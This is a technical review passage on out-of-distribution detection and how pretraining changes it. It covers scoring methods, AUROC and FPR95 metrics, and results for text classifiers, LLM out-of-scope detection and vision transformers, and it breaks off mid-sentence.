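# How large-scale pretraining changes out-of-distribution detection

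## What out-of-distribution detection measures and where pretraining enters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model belongs to the kind of data the model was built for. Researchers call that data in-distribution (ID), and in practice it is usually the training set of some task. Data from any other distribution is OOD. Early detectors used networks trained from scratch on the task's own data. Many current ones start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset such as web text or millions of photographs. Pretraining affects how well detection works and for which inputs, and further training on a task can strengthen or weaken the effect.

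*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies from users. The classifier has an output for each dish but none for "not food", so without a detector it labels every selfie as a dish. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) describes a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can refuse it or refer it to a person. Without detection, the system gives no sign of the error, because classifiers often attach high confidence to inputs that fit none of their classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%.

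Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in the earlier literature and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference if, for any δ below 1, some region holds more than δ of its probability and an arbitrarily small amount of the reference's. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because cars with car labels have zero probability there. Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the task, and a detector for an animal task should still flag the car even if its network processed thousands of car photographs during pretraining.

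Detecting a distribution shift is different from staying accurate under it, and studies often report only one. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measure both in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They argue that a model should generalise to unfamiliar inputs where it can, and that when an input belongs to no known class, the model should detect this and either abstain or use a conservative fallback.

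A model can stay accurate on out-of-distribution data even when its confidence barely distinguishes that data from the data it was trained on. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews was right on 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses, but its confidence separated the two sources with a score of only 57.5%, where 50% is guessing. The classifier was just as accurate on the Yelp reviews, so its failure to lower its confidence was not a defect. Confidence separated the sources better when the shift reduced accuracy. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost 12.2 points of accuracy on a second dataset, and its detection score there was 75.6%. A paper that reported only one of the two measures would therefore call the sentiment model either robust or nearly useless, depending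 on whether it reported accuracy or detection.

### Kinds of shift

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) separates semantic shift from non-semantic shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, as with the request for meal vouchers. In non-semantic shift, the class is known but its form differs, as when a photograph classifier receives a cartoon or a sketch. Other authors call roughly the same thing "covariate shift" or "background shift". A move from film reviews to book reviews is non-semantic, since words of praise and complaint stay roughly constant while the subject matter changes.

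Most detection research targets semantic shift because, as Yang and colleagues explain, an image classifier should generalise to a sketched dog rather than flag it. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want predictions only on scans that closely match the training data. Zhang and colleagues test for this generalisation in what they call full-spectrum detection, which treats restyled and degraded images of known classes as in-distribution. Rejecting a blurry dog therefore counts as an error, and every method they tried had serious trouble with the test.

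A shift is near or far depending on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses what has become the standard example. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, including mammals, fish, flowers, trees and vehicles. For a model trained on it, the ten classes of the related collection CIFAR-10, such as cat, deer, truck and ship, are a near shift. The street-number photographs in SVHN are a far shift. The best detectors before that paper scored around 99% on SVHN and around 85% on CIFAR-10. The three researchers also took the near test themselves and scored 96%. Pretrained models have since closed most of the gap, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil,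 2026) reports results close to that human score without using labels.

The distinction between near and far datasets is imprecise. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, counts a dataset as near if only the classes change and as far if the style or domain obviously changes too, so detectors may succeed on far datasets partly because of low-level image statistics. For its successor, Zhang and colleagues could not sort unfamiliar images by meaning when the familiar set was ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed. This is practical but a little circular, because a dataset then counts as far if detectors already do well on it.

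*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures the shift by the log of the probability that a group of classifiers confuses unfamiliar images with each familiar class. More negative values mean a farther shift, and the threshold between near and far is −6.5. CIFAR-100 against street numbers is far for every class (−9.08 to −7.52). The values for CIFAR-10 against street numbers, which most papers classify as far, fall on both sides of the threshold (−7.25 to −6.27).

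### Four scores

Nearly every detector gives each input a single score and compares it with a threshold. In the formulas that follow, a higher score means a more familiar input.

The oldest and simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, $\ell_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The score is the largest of them:

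$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is 0.94 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.41 for logits of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 also give 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A classifier can therefore give a confident answer when the evidence for every class is weak, provided one logit is well above the others.

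MSP also has a blind spot for non-semantic shift, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives it in a few lines. Suppose an input's features split into a semantic part $\phi_s$, which depends on the label $y$, and an independent background part $\phi_b$, which does not. Then

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

and the background drops out. A detector based on how probable the whole text is, $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, keeps both parts. The experiments mostly agree with the algebra. The probability a language model assigned to the text beat MSP on 11 of 12 background-shift pairs, and MSP won on both pairs where the topics were new, by 78.9% to 60.2% on news stories.

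The other three scores ignore the class probabilities and work on features: the vector of numbers $f(x)$ that a network computes for an input, usually just before its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. From $N$ labelled training examples, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, they compute the mean feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix that all classes share:

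$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean, scaled by how the familiar features vary:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Scaling by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a deviation from the mean more weight in directions where the familiar data vary less. If the familiar data have a variance of 4 along one feature direction and 0.25 along another, an input 2 units from the mean along the first has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16.

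The label-free version, which Barkley and colleagues test on recent backbones, drops the classes. It fits one mean $\mu$ and one covariance to all the familiar features together:

$$S_{\text{global}}(x)=-\big(f(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}\big(\Sigma_{\text{all}}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that ensures the matrix is invertible. The method suits data with no classes, such as the prompts people type into a chatbot. But if two familiar classes lie on either side of the overall mean, an input in the empty space midway between them gets the best possible score.

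Both distances treat the familiar features as roughly Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of a trained classifier and found that each class failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z=f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

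$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

The detector used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. Its drawback is that it has to store the features of the whole training set.

Which score works best depends heavily on the unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The Mahalanobis detector then wrongly accepted 9% of street-number images but 84% of photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour detector accepted 28% of the street numbers and 48% of the places, and MSP accepted around 60% of each. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and also found that none was best overall. All of these scores are proxies for whether an input comes from another distribution, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that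 having odd features or leaving the classifier unsure is not the same thing.

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four unfamiliar ones, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. So 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Many papers report it as a percentage.

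AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.4. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar inputs that scored 0.7 and 0.5, so FPR95 is 50%.

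A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95 because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. If 90 of 100 familiar inputs score above every unfamiliar input and the other 10 score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.90. But to accept 95 familiar inputs, the detector must accept five of those 10, which requires a threshold below every unfamiliar score. It then accepts every unfamiliar input too, so its FPR95 is 100%.

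Real detectors are less extreme, but they can still combine a high AUROC with a high FPR95. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 89.9% for MSP on a CIFAR-10 network tested with street-number images. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP caught 32.5% of the street-number images, so its FPR95 was 67.5%. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 91.3% and an FPR95 of 59.7% for the same pair of datasets.

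Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, with the unfamiliar class as the positive one. The threshold then catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and the error rate is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues report this quantity under the clearer name FAR95, for false alarm rate. In the example with 100 familiar inputs, a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones rejects only the ten stragglers, so the detector's error rate is 10% instead of 100%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

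*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) documented the mismatch and noted that some papers never state which class they treat as positive. The mismatch persists in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, which declares the unfamiliar class positive but measures its false positive rate at the point where 95% of familiar data is correctly classified. In a table of near-shift results from *RankOOD* (2025), MSP on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 88.0% and an FPR95 of 48.2%. Under either definition, that is an error rate of nearly one half, far worse than most readers would expect from an AUROC of 88%.

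Benchmarks also overstate detectors' performance when they set a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, since a deployed system has just one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. ODIN missed 4.3% of images from one unfamiliar dataset, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% of the street numbers.

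AUROC also does not reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every unfamiliar input it could catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is a poor guide when the two groups differ greatly in size.

### Where pretraining enters

Each of the four scores uses either the network's logits or its features $f(x)$. Pretraining changes these outputs, so the same formula can work badly on one backbone (the network that turns inputs into features) and well on another. Developers use a pretrained backbone in three ways.

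Practitioners can keep a pretrained model's weights frozen and compute a distance score directly from its features. Barkley and colleagues favour this approach because it needs no labels and lets one model serve many tasks without a separately adapted copy for each.

To add a linear probe, the developer keeps the backbone frozen and trains a new final layer on the task's labels to act as a classifier. For example, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) includes a probe that maps the 1,536 features of a frozen image model to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which adds about 1.5 million weights. With the probe, the developer can compute MSP. The distance scores stay the same because the features don't change.

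Fine-tuning continues training all or most of a pretrained model's weights on the task. Fort and colleagues fine-tune an entire image model on CIFAR-100, then use its features to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning changes the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The training objective does not include the unfamiliar ones, so experiments are needed to tell whether the two become easier or harder to separate.

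The backbones were pretrained on different objectives. In supervised image pretraining, a network learns to predict the category of each image in a large labelled dataset. Fort and colleagues use a Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained this way on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories. A ViT is a transformer, an attention-based network design first developed for text.

Self-supervised image pretraining uses no labels. DINO, the best-known family, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 apply the idea at larger scale.

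CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. It places images and text in a shared feature space, where an image lies close to its own caption and far from other captions. A list of class names can therefore replace a trained classifier. This makes zero-shot detection possible, in which the detector needs the names of the familiar classes but no example images of them.

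For text, BERT-style pretraining hides some of the words in a passage and trains a transformer to predict them from the words on both sides. The original BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and RoBERTa, a similar model, on considerably more. This pretraining doesn't teach either model to sort text into a task's classes, so researchers usually add a classification layer and fine-tune the whole network, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in their comparison with older text models.

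## Text classifiers: pretrained transformers compared with models trained from scratch

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested seven text classifiers of older designs and four pretrained transformers as out-of-distribution detectors. They trained all eleven on SST-2, a collection of short extracts from professional film reviews labeled positive or negative. The out-of-distribution text came from five other datasets: 20 Newsgroups, which contains forum posts on subjects such as motorcycles and computer hardware; WMT16 and Multi30K, which contain English sentences from translation data; and RTE and SNLI, which contain sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. The detection score was maximum softmax probability (MSP).

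The simplest of the older models, bag of words, counts words and ignores their order. The other six represent each word with a word2vec or GloVe vector, a fixed list of numbers learned earlier from a large body of text. Two average the vectors, two pass them to a convolutional network, which combines short runs of neighbouring words, and two pass them to an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time.

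The main measure was FAR95, which here is the share of film reviews that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text. A detector that scores at random has a FAR95 of 95%.

| Model | Mean FAR95 (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | AUROC on 20 Newsgroups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 | 17 |
| Averaged word2vec | 86.2 | 51.8 | 19 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 | 44 |
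| LSTM, GloVe | 85.4 | 60.4 | 59 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 66.9 | 69.5 | 74 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 | 64 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 | 82 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 | 83 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 | 87 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 | 90 |

The pretrained transformers detect out-of-distribution text much better than the models trained from scratch, although even BERT Large wrongly flags nearly a third of ordinary film reviews at this threshold. Higher accuracy in classifying the reviews doesn't explain the difference. With word2vec vectors, the LSTM classified 87.5% of SST-2 reviews correctly and the convolutional network 85.3%, but the LSTM was much worse at detection.

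### How a detector does worse than chance

An AUROC of 17% means that in 83% of random pairs of a film review and a newsgroup post, the bag-of-words classifier was more confident about the post. This can happen because the classifier is trained to separate good reviews from bad ones, and nothing in that training constrains its confidence on other text.

Length may be part of the cause. A linear bag-of-words classifier adds up a weight for each word, and its confidence grows with the size of the total. A short review whose weights add up to 1 gets a confidence of 0.73. A 200-word post with an average weight of only 0.02 totals 4 and gets 0.98. Averaging removes this effect, but averaged word2vec vectors did almost as badly on the newsgroup posts, so length can't be the only cause.

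Reversing the score would raise the bag-of-words result on newsgroup posts from 17% to 83%, but it would lower the result on Multi30K from 77% to 23%. A developer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar text to expect can't know whether to reverse the score.

The pretrained transformers stayed above chance on all five datasets, but pretraining doesn't guarantee that. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on RTE scored 45.1% when SNLI was the unfamiliar set. Its accuracy was 75.1% on RTE and 82.0% on SNLI, so higher confidence on the unfamiliar data was justified.

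### Requests to a dialogue system

The same paper excludes test pairs from different tasks, such as film reviews against sentence pairs, because users usually know what a system is for. They are more likely to make a request that resembles those the system handles but that it cannot carry out. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of such requests, now known as CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

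The CLINC150 dataset contains 22,500 requests that cover 150 intents, or actions a user may want, in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are for testing. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the style is similar. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Some out-of-scope requests were workers' failed attempts to write in-scope ones. Others came from prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, though only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope.

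Larson and colleagues found that with a confidence threshold, BERT caught 52.3% of out-of-scope requests, a convolutional network 30.9%, and a linear bag-of-words classifier 18.0%. All three classified at least 88% of in-scope requests correctly. The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose the threshold with the best overall validation score. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation requests were out of scope, so that score favoured a lenient threshold.

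Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* by reporting AUROC and FPR95 (again, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts). They fine-tuned the transformers on the in-scope requests and used GloVe vectors for the convolutional network and the LSTM.

| Model and score on CLINC150 | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
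|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 | 43.9 |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 | 50.7 |
| Convolutional, MSP | 94.1 | 24.4 |
| Convolutional, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 27.8 |
| BERT Base, Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 7.3 |

RoBERTa does best here too, but the older models score well above chance. The poor scores in the film-review test are therefore due as much to that test as to the models. One likely difference is that an intent usually depends on topic words, whose absence a classifier can detect, while sentiment does not.

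The Mahalanobis distance helped RoBERTa on every dataset in the study, but it didn't reliably help the convolutional network. The SNIPS dataset has seven intents, some of which the researchers held out as unfamiliar. Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis on this dataset raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 95.3% to 97.6% but lowered the convolutional network's from 93.7% to 87.1%.

Podolskiy and colleagues trace RoBERTa's advantage to the geometry of its features. After fine-tuning, each intent forms a tight cluster, and the cluster centres lie almost at right angles to one another. The average cosine similarity between centres on CLINC150 is 0, against 0.35 for the convolutional network. With 150 such clusters, the familiar data take up roughly 150 directions of the feature space and barely vary along the rest. The label-free Mahalanobis distance can be split along these directions:

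$$d(x)=\sum_i \frac{y_i(x)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i(x)$ is how far the input lies from the overall mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the familiar data in that direction. Out-of-scope requests stand out because they have noticeable components in the low-variance directions, where even a small deviation adds a lot to the distance. The researchers did not see this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. However, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection with frozen language models when the unfamiliar text comes from a different domain.

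Most of the remaining errors involve out-of-scope requests that closely resemble a supported intent. The detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message because the nearest intent covers sending one. It also matched a question about an actress's age to the intent for asking the assistant its own age. Some errors came from mislabeled data. For example, one request for today's weather forecast was labeled out-of-scope even though weather is one of the 150 intents.

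### Model size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) can do harm, and that more diverse pretraining data can help. These conclusions rest on accuracy under distribution shift. When sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2 were tested on the longer amateur reviews of IMDb, BERT Base lost 4.4 points of accuracy, BERT Large lost 5.3, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, lost only 2.8. On reading-comprehension questions, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6 when the articles changed from CNN to Daily Mail.

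Their detection results, in the first table above, only partly agree. Distillation hurt detection, lowering mean AUROC from 88.1% for BERT Base to 83.1% for DistilBERT. Model size made little difference. The evidence on pretraining data is mixed, because RoBERTa had a slightly higher mean AUROC than any other model but a much worse FAR95 than BERT Large. With Multi30K as the out-of-distribution data, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 61% of film reviews, compared with 23% for BERT Large.

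Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger models detected out-of-distribution inputs better on CLINC150, with a smaller difference on ROSTD, another set of dialogue requests. Distillation worsened detection with MSP but not with the Mahalanobis distance, so it may harm the classifier's confidence more than its features. RoBERTa also did better than BERT, and the researchers suggest this was because its pretraining data were larger and more diverse. Comparing one pair of models can't establish that, since their training procedures also differ.

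### Confidence against likelihood

All the older scores in these comparisons come from classifiers. A language model allows another kind of score, based on how predictable a text is. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares the two using models of similar size, a RoBERTa classifier with 110 million weights and a GPT-2 language model with 117 million, both fine-tuned on the familiar data. The language model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the $T$ tokens of a text:

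$$S_{\text{PPL}}(x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\Big)$$

This likelihood score is the inverse of perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. As the algebra in the previous section implies, likelihood is better for detecting background shift, and classifier confidence is better for detecting new classes. On encyclopaedia entries from unseen categories, confidence scored 88.8%, compared with 75.4% for likelihood.

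Differences in background between two sources of text are often very easy to detect. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both short film reviews and Yelp reviews separated them with an AUROC of 99.8%, whereas the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model gave an AUROC of 57.5%.

Both scores have failures that can't be predicted from either kind of shift. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Classifiers often learn to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, so they stay confident on these pairs, and MSP scored 55.0% where likelihood scored 98.3%. Likelihood fails on repetitive text. When "and true is true" was added five times to the first sentence of each pair, likelihood's result fell to 19.6%. If a model gives ten ordinary tokens a probability of 0.1 each, their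 score is 0.1. Adding ten repeated tokens at 0.9 each would raise the score of the whole text to 0.3, making the odder text look more familiar.

### What changes besides pretraining

BERT and an LSTM with GloVe vectors differ in architecture, size, training objective and what their pretraining covered. Most of the older models also used some pretraining, because their word vectors came from large text collections. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, so the amount of text alone can't explain BERT's lead. A cleaner experiment would train the same transformer on the same labels twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Podolskiy and colleagues include this control.

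In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on familiar text, trained the same architecture on that text from random weights, and used perplexity as the out-of-distribution score for both. The model without pretraining had the higher AUROC on CLINC150 (91.7% against 89.8%), SST (96.6% against 92.7%) and ROSTD (99.1% against 98.7%). When the familiar text was posts about recreation from 20 Newsgroups, its AUROC was 11 points higher.

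Wu and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-2's pretraining text was so broad that it probably included material like the "unfamiliar" examples, so the model could predict them well. A further experiment suggests that a pretrained model can still be useful as a teacher. They used the fine-tuned GPT-2 to teach a model that started from random weights, and this student reached 98.0% on SST, compared with 94.1% when the student started from GPT-2's own weights.

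This finding doesn't overturn the results for BERT, because perplexity and classifier confidence use a model differently. Broad pretraining can give a classifier better features and also lower a language model's perplexity on out-of-distribution text. But the finding does mean that the lead of pretrained transformers over older classifiers doesn't measure how much pretraining adds.

### The comparison with current models

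*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) cites earlier studies in which large language models struggled to detect out-of-scope dialogue requests and trailed BERT-based classifiers that had full training data. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, got a different result on CLINC150 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", but no training examples. It caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa that had learned "out of scope" as an extra class and 36.4% for a word-count classifier.

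Much of that gap could come from how readily each system rejects requests. The F1 scores in the paper imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, against about 84% of Claude's, so RoBERTa was rejecting too rarely. Claude's figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope requests. In the 2021 study, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance caught 92.7% of out-of-scope requests while wrongly rejecting 5% of in-scope ones. The older detector is therefore still competitive on this dataset, provided a developer has 15,000 labelled requests to train it on.

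*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) repeats the comparison with features instead of prompted answers, on 12 datasets of news, reviews, messages and other text. It applies ten standard detectors to each model's frozen features. Averaged over detectors and datasets, GloVe has an AUROC of 66.1% and BERT 67.7%, so without fine-tuning BERT hardly improves on word vectors. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, reaches 78.0%, but only in a version trained further to place texts of similar meaning close together. A version with the same architecture and size, adapted only to predict missing words, averages 62.7%, which is below GloVe.

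Even the best features are little help in detecting a change of sentiment. With positive IMDb reviews as the familiar data and negative ones as the unfamiliar data, no model averaged above 56.5%. In a smaller test, Xiao and Fan gave the language model Mistral 100 positive reviews and asked it to rate how abnormal other reviews were, and it scored 73.1%. Across all 12 datasets, however, the same prompting method averaged 55.9%, while a nearest-neighbour detector on Mistral's features averaged 79.2%.

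## Images and DNA: pretrained models compared with earlier detectors

The comparisons of BERT with older text models did not include a control in which the same network was trained with and without pretraining. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) had already run that experiment for images in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, using a Wide ResNet, a kind of convolutional network. Kaiming He and two co-authors had argued the year before that pretraining on ImageNet only speeds up training, because a network that starts from random weights reaches the same accuracy if it trains for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this for accuracy but disputed it for other properties, including out-of-distribution detection.

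### One network, with and without pretraining

One copy of the network trained from scratch on the task for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The other trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of the task's images, then for 10 or 20 epochs on the task. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 200 of ImageNet's classes. The score was maximum softmax probability (MSP), and each task had eight sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, first for the network trained from scratch and then for the pretrained one.

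| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Synthetic blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
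| Scenes (Places365) | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
| Other object classes | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |
| Mean | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

The "other object classes" come from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network, from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 network, and from the larger ImageNet collection for the Tiny ImageNet network.

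The mean for CIFAR-100 rose by nearly 14 points, but almost all of the gain came from the two kinds of random noise. The network trained from scratch was about as confident on noise as on real CIFAR-100 photographs, and pretraining fixed this. The average on the other six sets rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%, and the score on CIFAR-10, the near shift, didn't rise. For Tiny ImageNet, the average without the two noise sets fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.8%. Only the CIFAR-10 network improved on every set.

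One possible reason for the weak Tiny ImageNet result is that Hendrycks and colleagues removed its 200 classes from the pretraining data, so pretraining never covered the familiar classes. They did not do this for the CIFAR detection tests. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled because the networks trained from scratch used dropout (randomly switching off units during training), while the pretrained ones did not use it during fine-tuning. Still, it is the closest thing to a direct measurement in the early literature. For a convolutional network on near shifts, the measured effect of pretraining is between roughly −1 and +4 points.

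### A vision transformer on the near test

Two years later, Fort and colleagues reported a much larger improvement on the near shift where the Wide ResNet had gained nothing, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned all the weights of a Vision Transformer (ViT), pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, to classify CIFAR-100. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images, because the features were better without it.

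The detector was the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the fine-tuned network's features for the CIFAR-100 training images. No CIFAR-10 images were used in training or in fitting the distance.

The earlier record on this test was an AUROC of 85.6%. A standard-sized ViT reached 95.5%, and a version with a convolutional ResNet-50 in front of the transformer reached 96.2%, the paper's headline figure when rounded to 96%. A larger transformer, ViT-L, reached 98.0%, and an ensemble of ViTs reached 98.1%. With MSP as the score, the standard ViT still reached 91.9% and the large one 94.3%, so most of the improvement over the record didn't depend on the choice of score.

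With the roles reversed, so that CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 unfamiliar, the record rose from 95.1% to 98.5%, a smaller gain because there was less room for improvement. The advance was limited to near shifts. On a far shift, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and street numbers as the unfamiliar, the model that had scored 96.2% reached 97.8%, slightly below the best earlier detectors' score of about 99%.

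An AUROC of 96% still leaves a fair number of errors. When Fort and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the model wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 37.7% when using MSP.

This matters for the comparison with people. The researchers' own score of 95.9% came from three sessions covering 3,780 images in all. They looked at 20 images at a time and clicked on those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, which meant remembering ten classes instead of a hundred. A click is a yes-or-no answer and gives no ranking, and in that case the AUROC reduces to the average of two accuracies:

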